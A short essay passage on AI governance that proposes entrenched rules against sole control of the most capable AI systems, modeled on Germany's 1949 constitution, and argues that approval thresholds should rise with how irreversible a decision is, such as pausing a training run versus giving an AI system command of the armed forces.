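A few rules should be very hard to change because they keep other rules open to change. Germany's 1949 constitution, written after Nazi rule, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but lets parliament amend most of the rest by two-thirds majorities. For AI, a comparable list might include free elections, courts that can overrule the government, and a ban on any company or official having sole control of the most capable systems.

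Even these rules could do harm if someone interpreted them badly. A government could call every successful rival a threat to openness and shut it down, gaining the permanent lead that the rules were supposed to prevent. The power to act against a leading developer should therefore belong to more than one body.

The approval a decision requires should also depend on how hard the decision would be to reverse. A simple majority could be enough to pause a training run for three months, because the developer can resume afterwards. Giving an AI system command of the armed forces with no way to take it back should require two-thirds majorities in two successive parliaments, with an election in between.
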